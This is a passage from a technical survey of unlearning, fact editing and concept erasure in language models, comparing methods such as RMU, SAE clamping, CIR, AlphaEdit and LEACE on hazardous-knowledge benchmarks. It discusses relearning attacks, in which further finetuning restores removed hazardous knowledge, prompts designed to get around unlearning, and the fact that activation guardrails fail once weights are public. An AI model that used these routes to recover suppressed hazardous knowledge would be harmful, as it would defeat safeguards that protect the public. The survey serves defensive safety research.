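Farrell and colleagues tried to do the same with SAE latents, without changing any weights. To make sure the model already knew the answers, they kept only questions it got right in all 24 orders of the four options. The unlearning test in SAEBench uses the same filter.

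One experiment tested a latent that responds to text about evolution and natural selection on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. With the latent set to zero, the model still gave the correct answer with a probability above 99%. Holding the latent at about −20 whenever it was active made the model choose a wrong option with equal confidence, and barely affected its performance on ordinary web text.

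If the model had stored the fact only in this latent, zeroing it would have been enough. Clamping it to −20 goes well beyond removing the latent's contribution and pushes the activation away from the topic. This resembles RMU in that a detector recognizes the topic and a large vector then disrupts the computation.

To make the model unlearn more than a few questions, Farrell and colleagues chose latents that were often active on hazardous text and rarely active on Wikipedia text. Clamping 10 to 20 of these in Gemma 2 2B removed about as much hazardous knowledge as RMU. It lowered accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions more than RMU did, but raised the loss on web text less.

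They also tested whether the direction of the edit matters. They still used the original latents to determine when to intervene, but clamped a randomly chosen latent in place of each one. In Gemma 2 2B, this removed much less knowledge and raised the loss more. In the older Gemma 2B, the random latents worked as well as the original ones, so the dictionary may have been useful there only for detecting the topic.

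### Later SAE methods

Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, kept the clamping but made it conditional on the whole input:

1. Rank latents by their mean squared value on hazardous text relative to ordinary text, and keep a small number of the best, such as 20.
2. For each input, compute the share of tokens on which at least one of these latents is active.
3. If the share is above the 95th percentile for ordinary text, clamp all the chosen latents to a large negative value at every token. Otherwise, change nothing.

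This method is called Dynamic SAE Guardrails. In an ablation with the same latents, strong clamping on all inputs lowered MMLU accuracy, while conditional clamping kept it above 99% of the original and removed at least as much hazardous knowledge.

These MMLU questions cover history, geography, computer science and ageing, so they can't measure damage to harmless biology. This gap is serious because the guardrail also did well with latents that Muhamed and colleagues found just by searching latent descriptions for "Biology". A test on news articles is more reassuring because the text to forget and the text to keep came from the same source. The guardrail removed 98.5% of the measured knowledge of the text to forget and 4.2% of the measured knowledge of the text to keep.

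*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) uses latents to decide how to change the weights. It selects latents that are active more often and more strongly on hazardous text than on related harmless text. It then finetunes the model to keep these latents low on hazardous text and to keep activations on harmless text close to the original. The finetuning pushes latents only toward zero, which had no effect in Farrell and colleagues' example. But it acts on many latents in several layers, and it can change the weights that produce them.

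Llama 3.1 8B answered 74.1% of ordinary biology questions correctly after CRISP, 67.8% after RMU, and 76.8% with no editing. It also wrote more fluently about related harmless subjects after CRISP than after RMU, which sometimes made it produce gibberish. Part of this fluency probably comes from an extra term in CRISP's loss that preserves coherent text and doesn't involve latents. On cybersecurity, RMU kept more of Llama's general knowledge than CRISP did.

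*Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) changed RMU's target by projecting the random vector onto the subspace spanned by the directions of the latents least active on hazardous text. It also penalized weight changes outside the subspace of the most relevant latents. Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on WMDP cybersecurity was 3.22% lower than with RMU.

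Wang and colleagues describe the target subspace as orthogonal to all the relevant directions, but their procedure makes the directions orthogonal only within each set. They used 1,024 latents to build the subspaces, and the model has 2,304 dimensions. If each set has that many latents and the two subspaces are unrelated, a vector from one would have 1,024/2,304, or about 44%, of its squared length in the other. They would need to try a random subspace of the same size to show that the choice of latents helps.

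### Removing common directions first

PCA-based methods use principal components to decide what an edit should leave alone. The reason lies in how training changes a weight matrix. If a module receives the activation a and the gradient at its output is g, one training step changes the matrix by −η·g·aᵀ. For another input a′, the output then changes by

−η · g · (aᵀa′).

The side effect on other text therefore depends on the dot product of the two activations. Suppose each activation is the sum of a common part m, with a squared length of 9, and a specific part, with a squared length of 1, and that all these parts are at right angles. The dot product of a, the activation for the fact to be forgotten, with itself is 10. Its dot product with the activation for an unrelated fact is 9, so the step affects the unrelated fact 90% as strongly. If we subtract m from a before computing the step, the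 dot products with these two activations become 1 and 0.

Real models behave much like this. When Sondej and Yang made a small Llama model unlearn that the capital of France is Paris, the step weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as much as it weakened the Paris fact.

Their method, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), subtracts the mean and the leading principal components from the activations, does the same for the gradients, and computes the weight update from what remains. They settled on 24 components for activations and 36 for gradients, but anything from 12 to 48 worked about equally well. They had first tried zeroing individual coordinates of the activations and gradients, which had a side effect 5% as large as the intended effect, compared with 33% for masking individual weights. Projecting out principal components worked better still, which they attribute to superposition,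 since one coordinate can take part in several representations.

Sondej and Yang also found that side effects predict whether unlearning lasts. Across 50 runs, the forgetting achieved before the model's general loss had risen by 0.1% survived further training, but most of the later forgetting did not. They attribute this to further training repairing the common representations that a disruptive edit has damaged.

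Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer a related theory. They estimate that after T steps of further training, the share of an edit that is undone along principal component k is about

1 − exp(−b·σₖ²·T),

where σₖ² is the variance along the component and b is a constant. If b·T = 0.05, a component with a variance of 100 recovers 99% and one with a variance of 1 recovers 5%. Ordinary unlearning changes mostly the high-variance components, which are the ones that recover fastest. The formula assumes that the model responds linearly to small changes in its weights, so it is only a rough guide.

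Xiao and colleagues therefore remove the mean and leading components from the activation before computing the loss. They call this Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) and combine it with CIR, which acts later, on the update.

### The results side by side

The table gives percentages for WMDP biology. Each experiment used its own questions and settings, so only rows from the same experiment are comparable. Muhamed and colleagues counted only questions that the unedited model answered correctly with the answer choices in every order, so that model's scores are 100% by construction. "MLP loss", Sondej and Yang's alternative to RMU's loss, makes the outputs of MLP blocks unlike the original ones.

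| Experiment | Method | Hazardous questions | MMLU | Hazardous questions after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muhamed, Gemma 2 2B | RMU | 50.0 | 99.5 | Rises quickly |
| | Clamped latents (Farrell) | 59.2 | 99.0 | Not tested |
| | Conditional clamping | 29.6 | 99.3 | Rises gradually |
| Ashuach, Gemma 2 2B | Unedited | 55.3 | 46.3 | – |
| | RMU | 27.8 | 42.8 | Not tested |
| | CRISP | 29.7 | 46.3 | Not tested |
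| Ashuach, Llama 3.1 8B | Unedited | 68.3 | 61.2 | – |
| | RMU | 34.5 | 59.5 | Not tested |
| | CRISP | 30.9 | 60.3 | Not tested |
| Xiao, Llama 3.1 8B | Unedited | 64.0 | 65.1 | – |
| | RMU | 26.7 | 45.5 | 49.8 |
| | RMU with CIR | 27.9 | 63.7 | 47.6 |
| | RMU with CIR and MCU | 32.2 | 63.5 | 39.5 |
| | MLP loss | 29.9 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| | MLP loss with CIR | 22.1 | 64.8 | 29.7 |
| | MLP loss with CIR and MCU | 22.8 | 64.5 | 26.4 |

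RMU's results depend heavily on its settings. On Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered MMLU by less than 2 points in one experiment and by nearly 20 in another, where it also removed more of the targeted knowledge. This gap is larger than most differences between methods. Ashuach and colleagues tried 200 settings for each method, which makes their comparison one of the fairer ones.

Removing common directions from RMU's updates restored most of the lost general knowledge, but it lowered accuracy on hazardous questions after further training only from 49.8% to 47.6%. With the MLP loss, the same change lowered that accuracy from 58.8% to 29.7%. Removing these directions therefore reliably reduces side effects, but how much it helps the unlearning persist depends on the loss.

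*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) later tested CRISP's persistence by further training RMU and CRISP models on related text that didn't contain the answers. Both regained accuracy, but the recovery soon levelled off. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that Llama models regained 27 points of accuracy after unlearning with RMU and 30 after Adaptive-RMU, and that some other models regained little only because unlearning had ruined their general performance. Low recovery is therefore a good sign only if the model still works. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), existing methods mostly hide knowledge instead of removing it.

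Recovery after unlearning does not always show that the knowledge was still hidden in the model. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), a measure of an RMU model's knowledge of fictional people rose from 0.035 to 0.999 after further training, but that training included the removed facts, so the model could have relearned them. Muhamed and colleagues' persistence test has the same weakness because its training used the test questions.

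*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) reports the strongest results for PCA. The method shrinks the leading components of the weight gradient instead of deleting them. It was compared with RMU and four other methods on three models and five datasets, with 30 tuning trials each and the same limit on disruption. After further training, the probability of the unwanted answers had fallen 4 to 40 times as much as with the best alternative. The ratios are large partly because the alternatives achieved little within the limit. For Llama on WMDP biology, RMU hardly changed the probability even before further training.

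Sondej and colleagues measured the probability of producing the answer, so these results don't translate directly into multiple-choice scores. In the earlier work on CIR, losses that act on the model's output stopped it from recalling answers but not from recognizing them among four options. RepSelect also uses a loss that acts on the output.

### Gating, weights and directions

Much of the guardrail's advantage comes from acting only on flagged inputs, as the ablation with the same latents showed. RMU must also separate hazardous from ordinary text, but it has to do so by training the model's weights. A fairer test of the dictionary would use a dense probe on the raw activation to decide when to clamp.

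Editing weights and editing activations also protect against different people. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without a guardrail, so clamping offers no protection once the model is public. Clamping can help when users reach the model only through a company's servers, even if they can pay to have it finetuned. In Muhamed and colleagues' test, an RMU model with the guardrail stayed near 25% throughout further training, while RMU alone and the guardrail alone did not.

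The choice between editing weights and editing activations also explains most of one result that seems to favour SAE directions. On prompts designed to get around the unlearning, Wang and colleagues' method allowed 13.59% fewer correct hazardous answers than clamping latents did, but only 2.83% fewer than RMU. RMU, which edits weights and uses no dictionary, therefore achieved most of the same improvement over clamping.

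Xiao and colleagues' comparison of subspaces is better evidence about directions because it varies only the directions removed. They used the MLP loss with CIR. Accuracy after further training was 26.4% on biology and 31.6% on cybersecurity when they removed the mean and the leading components, 29.3% and 36.9% when they removed an equal number of middle components, and 29.7% and 37.6% when they removed an equal number of random directions. Removing random directions was no better than removing none, as expected, since they contain so little of the activation.

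However, both the differences and the test sets are small. Xiao and colleagues tested on a fifth of the questions left after filtering. If they kept about as many as Sondej and Yang, who had 144 on biology and 203 on cybersecurity, each question is worth two to four points. The larger effect of CIR on the MLP loss is harder to explain by chance, and Sondej and colleagues found a similar pattern when they restricted the weight update to one band of components at a time. Updates in low-variance bands generally removed more knowledge, and further training restored less of it.

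An edit should avoid disturbing everything else the model has learned, and high variance on hazardous text is only a proxy for that disturbance. Sondej and colleagues now recommend finding the components on the text to be retained and dividing the update along each component by its squared singular value. This approximately divides the update by the covariance of ordinary activations and gradients, so the edit changes the model least in the directions where ordinary text varies most.

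## Erasing a concept or inserting a fact using activation covariance

Sondej and colleagues limited the side effects of unlearning by shrinking weight updates most along high-variance components. The same reasoning gives a formula for the least disruptive way to insert a fact into a model or erase a concept from its activations.

### The cost of a weight change

Suppose an edit adds the matrix u dᵀ to a layer's weights. For an input activation a, the output changes by u(dᵀa), so d determines which inputs trigger the edit and u determines what it adds. The average squared change over other inputs is

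‖u‖² · dᵀΣd, where Σ = E[aaᵀ].

Σ is the second-moment matrix, which is a covariance matrix computed without subtracting the mean. Its eigenvectors are the principal components of the uncentred activations, and in that basis the cost is a simple sum,

‖u‖² · (λ₁d₁² + λ₂d₂² + …),

where λᵢ is the mean squared activation along component i.

Take Σ = diag(100, 1) and a target input k = (0.6, 0.8), and require d·k = 1 so that the edit has its full effect on the target. With u of length 1, the costs are:

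| Choice of d | Value | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The target itself, k | (0.6, 0.8) | 36.6 |
| Proportional to Σ⁻¹k, the optimum | (0.009, 1.243) | 1.55 |
| Low-variance axis only | (0, 1.25) | 1.56 |

Using only the low-variance axis works well here because much of k lies along it. If k is (1, 0.1) instead, the minimum of the objective is 50, but using only the low-variance axis gives 100, slightly more than the 98 from using a multiple of k itself.

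The optimum doesn't depend on the coordinates, so rotating or rescaling the activations and recomputing Σ gives the same edit. Setting d proportional to k, by contrast, gives a different edit after rescaling. The principal components show which directions contribute to the quantity being minimized, but the calculation doesn't need them.

### ROME

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used this optimum to insert facts. They first added noise to the tokens of a subject, such as "Space Needle", and restored the model's original activations one at a time to see which ones brought back the correct answer. MLPs in the middle layers mattered most, at the subject's last token. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes the second matrix W of one such MLP. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it works as follows:

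1. Average the MLP activations at the subject's last token over several texts. This average is the key, k.
2. Find an MLP output v that makes the model answer "Paris", while keeping its predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones.
3. Add u dᵀ to W, with u = v − Wk and d = Σ⁻¹k / (kᵀΣ⁻¹k). Meng and colleagues estimate Σ from Wikipedia text.

The new matrix maps k exactly to v. On a question-answering test with GPT-2 XL, accuracy on the edited facts rose from 22.2% to 99.8%.

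*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) extends the method to many facts at once. This version, MEMIT, minimizes

‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ‖ΔK₀‖²,

where Δ is the weight change, K₁ and V₁ contain the keys and values of the new facts, and K₀ contains keys whose outputs should stay the same. The second term is the cost formula again. The standard sample for K₀ covers 44 million tokens according to *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (2025), far more than the several thousand independent keys that the calculation needs.

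### AlphaEdit

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the penalty on K₀ with a hard limit. It collects keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, computes the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, discards those with eigenvalues above 0.01, and projects the edit onto the rest. In the two-dimensional example, this means using only the low-variance axis. If the remaining eigenvalues were exactly zero, the edit wouldn't change the output for any preserved key. AlphaEdit also penalizes the size of the edit and any change to facts inserted earlier.

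Their main test inserts 2,000 false facts from the CounterFact dataset in batches of 100. It measures how often the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, on the original prompt and on paraphrases. For related subjects that should not change, it measures how often the correct answer still has the higher probability. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) repeated the test with the same code and continued to 10,000 edits. The table gives percentages for Llama 3 8B.

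| Method and source | Edits | New answer | Paraphrases | Related subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited (Fang) | 0 | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| ROME (Fang) | 2,000 | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| MEMIT (Fang) | 2,000 | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit (Fang) | 2,000 | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| AlphaEdit (Suresh) | 2,000 | 99.3 | 93.4 | 69.0 |
| AlphaEdit (Suresh) | 5,000 | 49.0 | 49.7 | 49.5 |
| AlphaEdit (Suresh) | 10,000 | 69.4 | 60.8 | 52.9 |

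Each score compares the probabilities of two answers, so a model that produces noise would score about 50%. Against that baseline, AlphaEdit is far better than ROME and MEMIT at 2,000 edits but has failed by 5,000 edits.

Even at 2,000 edits, AlphaEdit lost more than 20 points on related subjects, despite the projection. The formula averages an edit's damage over all text, so it can hide damage to inputs close to the target. In the two-dimensional example, an input at (0, 0.8) would receive 99% of the optimal edit.

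Fang and colleagues found that AlphaEdit kept Llama's scores on six general language tasks at their original level through 3,000 edits. In the longer test, Llama's MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to about 0.1 by 10,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan also found that the text generated after editing was incoherent, even when the probability scores were good, but they couldn't tell whether the edits or the published code caused this. AlphaEdit worked on Qwen 2.5 3B but failed on Gemma 2 2B and Phi-3. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that in Gemma the normalization after each MLP rescales the inserted value. The Phi-3 result is hard to interpret because the unedited model already scored near chance in their setup.

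### Why the protection runs out

Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that no eigenvalue of K₀K₀ᵀ is exactly zero in practice, so each edit slightly changes the preserved outputs, and the changes add up. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the total change to these outputs was often larger with AlphaEdit than with MEMIT. BetaEdit restores MEMIT's penalty alongside the projection. It also extends the projection to the keys of earlier edits, recomputing it every 1,000 edits. Liu, Liu and Li inserted facts one at a time and required the new answer to be the model's top choice, a stricter measure than the earlier one. All three methods in the table penalize changes to earlier edits.

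| Method | Llama 3 8B: 5,000 edits | 10,000 | Qwen3 4B: 5,000 | 10,000 | GPT-J: 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 87.1 | 0 | 85.3 | 0 | 74.5 | 27.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 95.9 | 82.6 |
| BetaEdit | 89.0 | 73.2 | 90.3 | 78.5 | 96.6 | 86.0 |

MEMIT's gradual penalty kept working through more edits than AlphaEdit's hard projection on two of the three models. On Llama, removing either the penalty or the protection of earlier keys from BetaEdit reduced its score after 5,000 edits to zero.

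AlphaEdit fails on Llama by 5,000 edits in both studies, but their results for GPT-J differ. Suresh and Hariharan report 48.3% at 5,000 edits and 97.8% at 10,000. Another 5,000 edits are unlikely to repair a ruined model, so the low score seems more likely to come from a fault in the run or the evaluation.

The projection may have contributed little to AlphaEdit's success. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu et al., 2026) reports that on Llama 3 8B the projection removes only a few dozen of more than 14,000 directions. Turning it off hardly changed the results over most of the range of settings tested, while changing the penalty on the size of the edit changed them greatly. When the threshold was lowered so that the projection removed more directions, related subjects were affected less, but the edits succeeded less often. The discarded directions evidently also carry information that the edits need,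 as in the example with k = (1, 0.1).

Yang and colleagues instead penalize each weight separately, by

Σᵢⱼ Fᵢⱼ Δᵢⱼ²,

where Fᵢⱼ is the average squared gradient of the model's loss with respect to that weight. Unlike the cost formula, F takes into account how later layers respond to a change in the MLP's output. But a penalty on individual weights depends on the model's own coordinates, which makes this a method where the basis can matter. After 1,000 edits, it kept 75.7% of related subjects correct, compared with 72.2% for an equal penalty on all weights, and success on the new facts was the same. Replacing the largest 1% of the F values in each layer with the median removed about half of this gain. Nobody has repeated the comparison in rotated coordinates, so we don't know how much of the gain depends on the neuron basis.

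### Paraphrases and logically related facts

Minimizing side effects can make an edit less reliable when the question changes. A paraphrase, or a different context before the subject, shifts the key slightly from k to k + δ, which changes the strength of the edit by d·δ. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) argues that Σ⁻¹ amplifies such shifts when several edits concern the same subject, because it gives low-variance directions large weights. If the shifts are equally large in all directions, their average squared effect is proportional to ‖d‖². For k = (1, 0.1), the d that minimizes side effects is (0.5, 5), and its ‖d‖² is about 25 times that of the multiple of k with the same effect on the target. But if the shifts have the same covariance as ordinary activations, Σ⁻¹ is still the best choice, so the problem depends on how paraphrases move the key.

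Edits that share a key also interfere with each other. Liu and colleagues created such conflicts by editing at the last token of the prompt, which is often a common word such as "is". After 300 edits, success on Llama was 54.7%, compared with 96.8% when they edited at the subject.

The editing objective cannot represent a change that ought to spread to related facts. If the Space Needle moves to Paris, a question about landmarks in Paris should get a new answer, but its key comes from "Paris", and the objective penalizes any change there. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits to Olmo 3 7B on Ripple, a benchmark for the effects of edits on related facts. AlphaEdit inserted 96.7% of the new facts but scored only 33.4% on specificity, the measure of unwanted changes, compared with 72.8% on CounterFact. Their own method scored 42.3% on specificity. Two other methods scored above 80%, but one inserted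 about half of the facts and the other 7%. Good results on CounterFact are therefore weak evidence about whether a model's related beliefs will be correct after an edit.

### LEACE

To erase a concept from activations, *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) first proves that no linear classifier can predict a label with lower loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss such as cross-entropy, if and only if every class has the same mean activation. The proof that equal means are sufficient is short. Replacing each activation with the mean of its class never raises a linear classifier's average convex loss. If all the means are equal, the classifier then receives the same vector every time and can't do better than a constant guess.

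Many edits make the means equal. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes them equal with the smallest average squared change:

1. Subtract the overall mean and whiten the activations, which makes the variance 1 in every direction.
2. Delete the directions along which the class means now differ.
3. Undo the whitening and add the mean back.

For a concept that is either present or absent, with δ the difference in means, μ the overall mean and Σ now the ordinary covariance, this reduces to

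r(h) = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

LEACE thus measures the concept along Σ⁻¹δ and removes it along δ. These are the reading and steering directions from the earlier example, in which the concept changed only the first of two correlated neurons. The table shows three edits applied to that example, assuming the two classes are equally common.

| Edit | Average squared change | Best linear classifier afterwards |
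|---|---|---|
| Delete the probe's weight direction | 0.24 | 60% |
| Delete the difference-in-means direction | 1.25 | 50% |
| LEACE | 0.44 | 50% |

Deleting the probe's direction changes the activations least but leaves the two means different. Deleting the difference in means replaces the first neuron's activation with a constant. LEACE replaces the first neuron's activation with its best prediction from the second neuron, so it keeps the noise the two neurons share.

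LEACE gives the same edit in every complete basis. If we write the activations as Rh, then δ becomes Rδ and Σ becomes RΣRᵀ, and the formula returns R·r(h). Deleting the difference-in-means direction doesn't have this property, since rescaling changes which directions are at right angles. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the two methods give the same edit when the activations have zero mean and are white.

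Repeatedly training a probe and deleting its direction removes many more dimensions than LEACE. Belrose and colleagues compared the two methods by erasing 18 part-of-speech categories from the model BERT. LEACE deleted 17 dimensions, while the repeated method deleted 360 over 20 rounds and still left a classifier able to do better than guessing the most common category.

The LEACE paper also erased part-of-speech information at every layer of larger models. In LLaMA 7B, LEACE raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. SAL, an earlier method that also makes the class means equal but ignores correlations between coordinates, raised it to 3.24, which is worse than predicting tokens from their frequencies alone. LEACE did less damage in all seven models tested. This is good evidence that using the covariance reduces side effects, though part of the difference may arise because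 SAL lacks LEACE's correction for the overall mean. Deleting random directions had no effect on LLaMA 7B, but, as with other random controls, those directions may contain very little of the activation.

### What remains readable

Equal means don't guarantee that the concept has been erased. Suppose one coordinate is +1 for female nurses and male professors and −1 for male nurses and female professors, with all four groups equally large. The mean is zero for both genders, so LEACE doesn't change this coordinate. A linear probe trained only on nurses can predict gender from it perfectly, and a neural network that can also tell the professions apart can predict gender perfectly for both. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore distinguishes equal means overall from equal means within each class of the main task.

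This may explain a result on real biographies, where Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase gender from BERT's activations and then predicted people's professions. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognized their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they retrained the classifier on the edited activations, the gap rose to 0.158. The edit had left differences between men and women within professions, and the retrained classifier used them.

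Some linear scores can also remain informative, because the theorem covers convex losses, which don't include accuracy or AUROC. Suppose a score is always 0 when the concept is absent, and when it is present the score is 1 in 90% of cases and −9 in the other 10%. Both means are 0, but a threshold of 0.5 classifies 95% of balanced examples correctly.

The layers after an edit are nonlinear, so the model may still be able to use what remains of the concept. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

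### When the new text has a different covariance

A covariance matrix from one kind of text can be misleading for another. Suppose the new inputs in the first example have Σ = diag(1, 100). The edit that was optimal for the old inputs now has a loss of 155, while choosing d = k gives a loss of 64. A few tokens with massive activations can also dominate Σ and make it a poor description of the other tokens.

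Fact editing methods usually estimate activation covariance from Wikipedia, even for chat models that mostly process other text. *Moir* (2026) reports that a Wikipedia sample does not capture the changes that chat training makes to activations. It instead has the chat model generate the sample, starting each text from one random token, and reports that this sample matched the deployed model's activations better.

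*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares two samples for estimating the covariance in models that write by filling in masked tokens, and so usually see incomplete text. Using partly masked text instead of complete text raised success on paraphrases by 2.6 percentage points. The sample therefore affects how well an edit generalizes as well as its side effects, though the gain was small and both samples came from the same source of text.

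Yang and colleagues report more encouraging results, but for gradients rather than activation covariance. They estimated F from 1,000 MMLU exam questions, and after 1,000 edits the model's scores on programming, instruction following and four other tasks stayed stable. Reducing the sample to 50 questions lowered the score on related subjects by only about one point. Belrose and colleagues fitted and evaluated LEACE's language-model edits on samples of the same text collections, so their results don't show how well the erasure carries over to different text. If the class means still differ in new text after the edit, the guarantee doesn't apply, and a linear probe trained on that text may detect the concept again.
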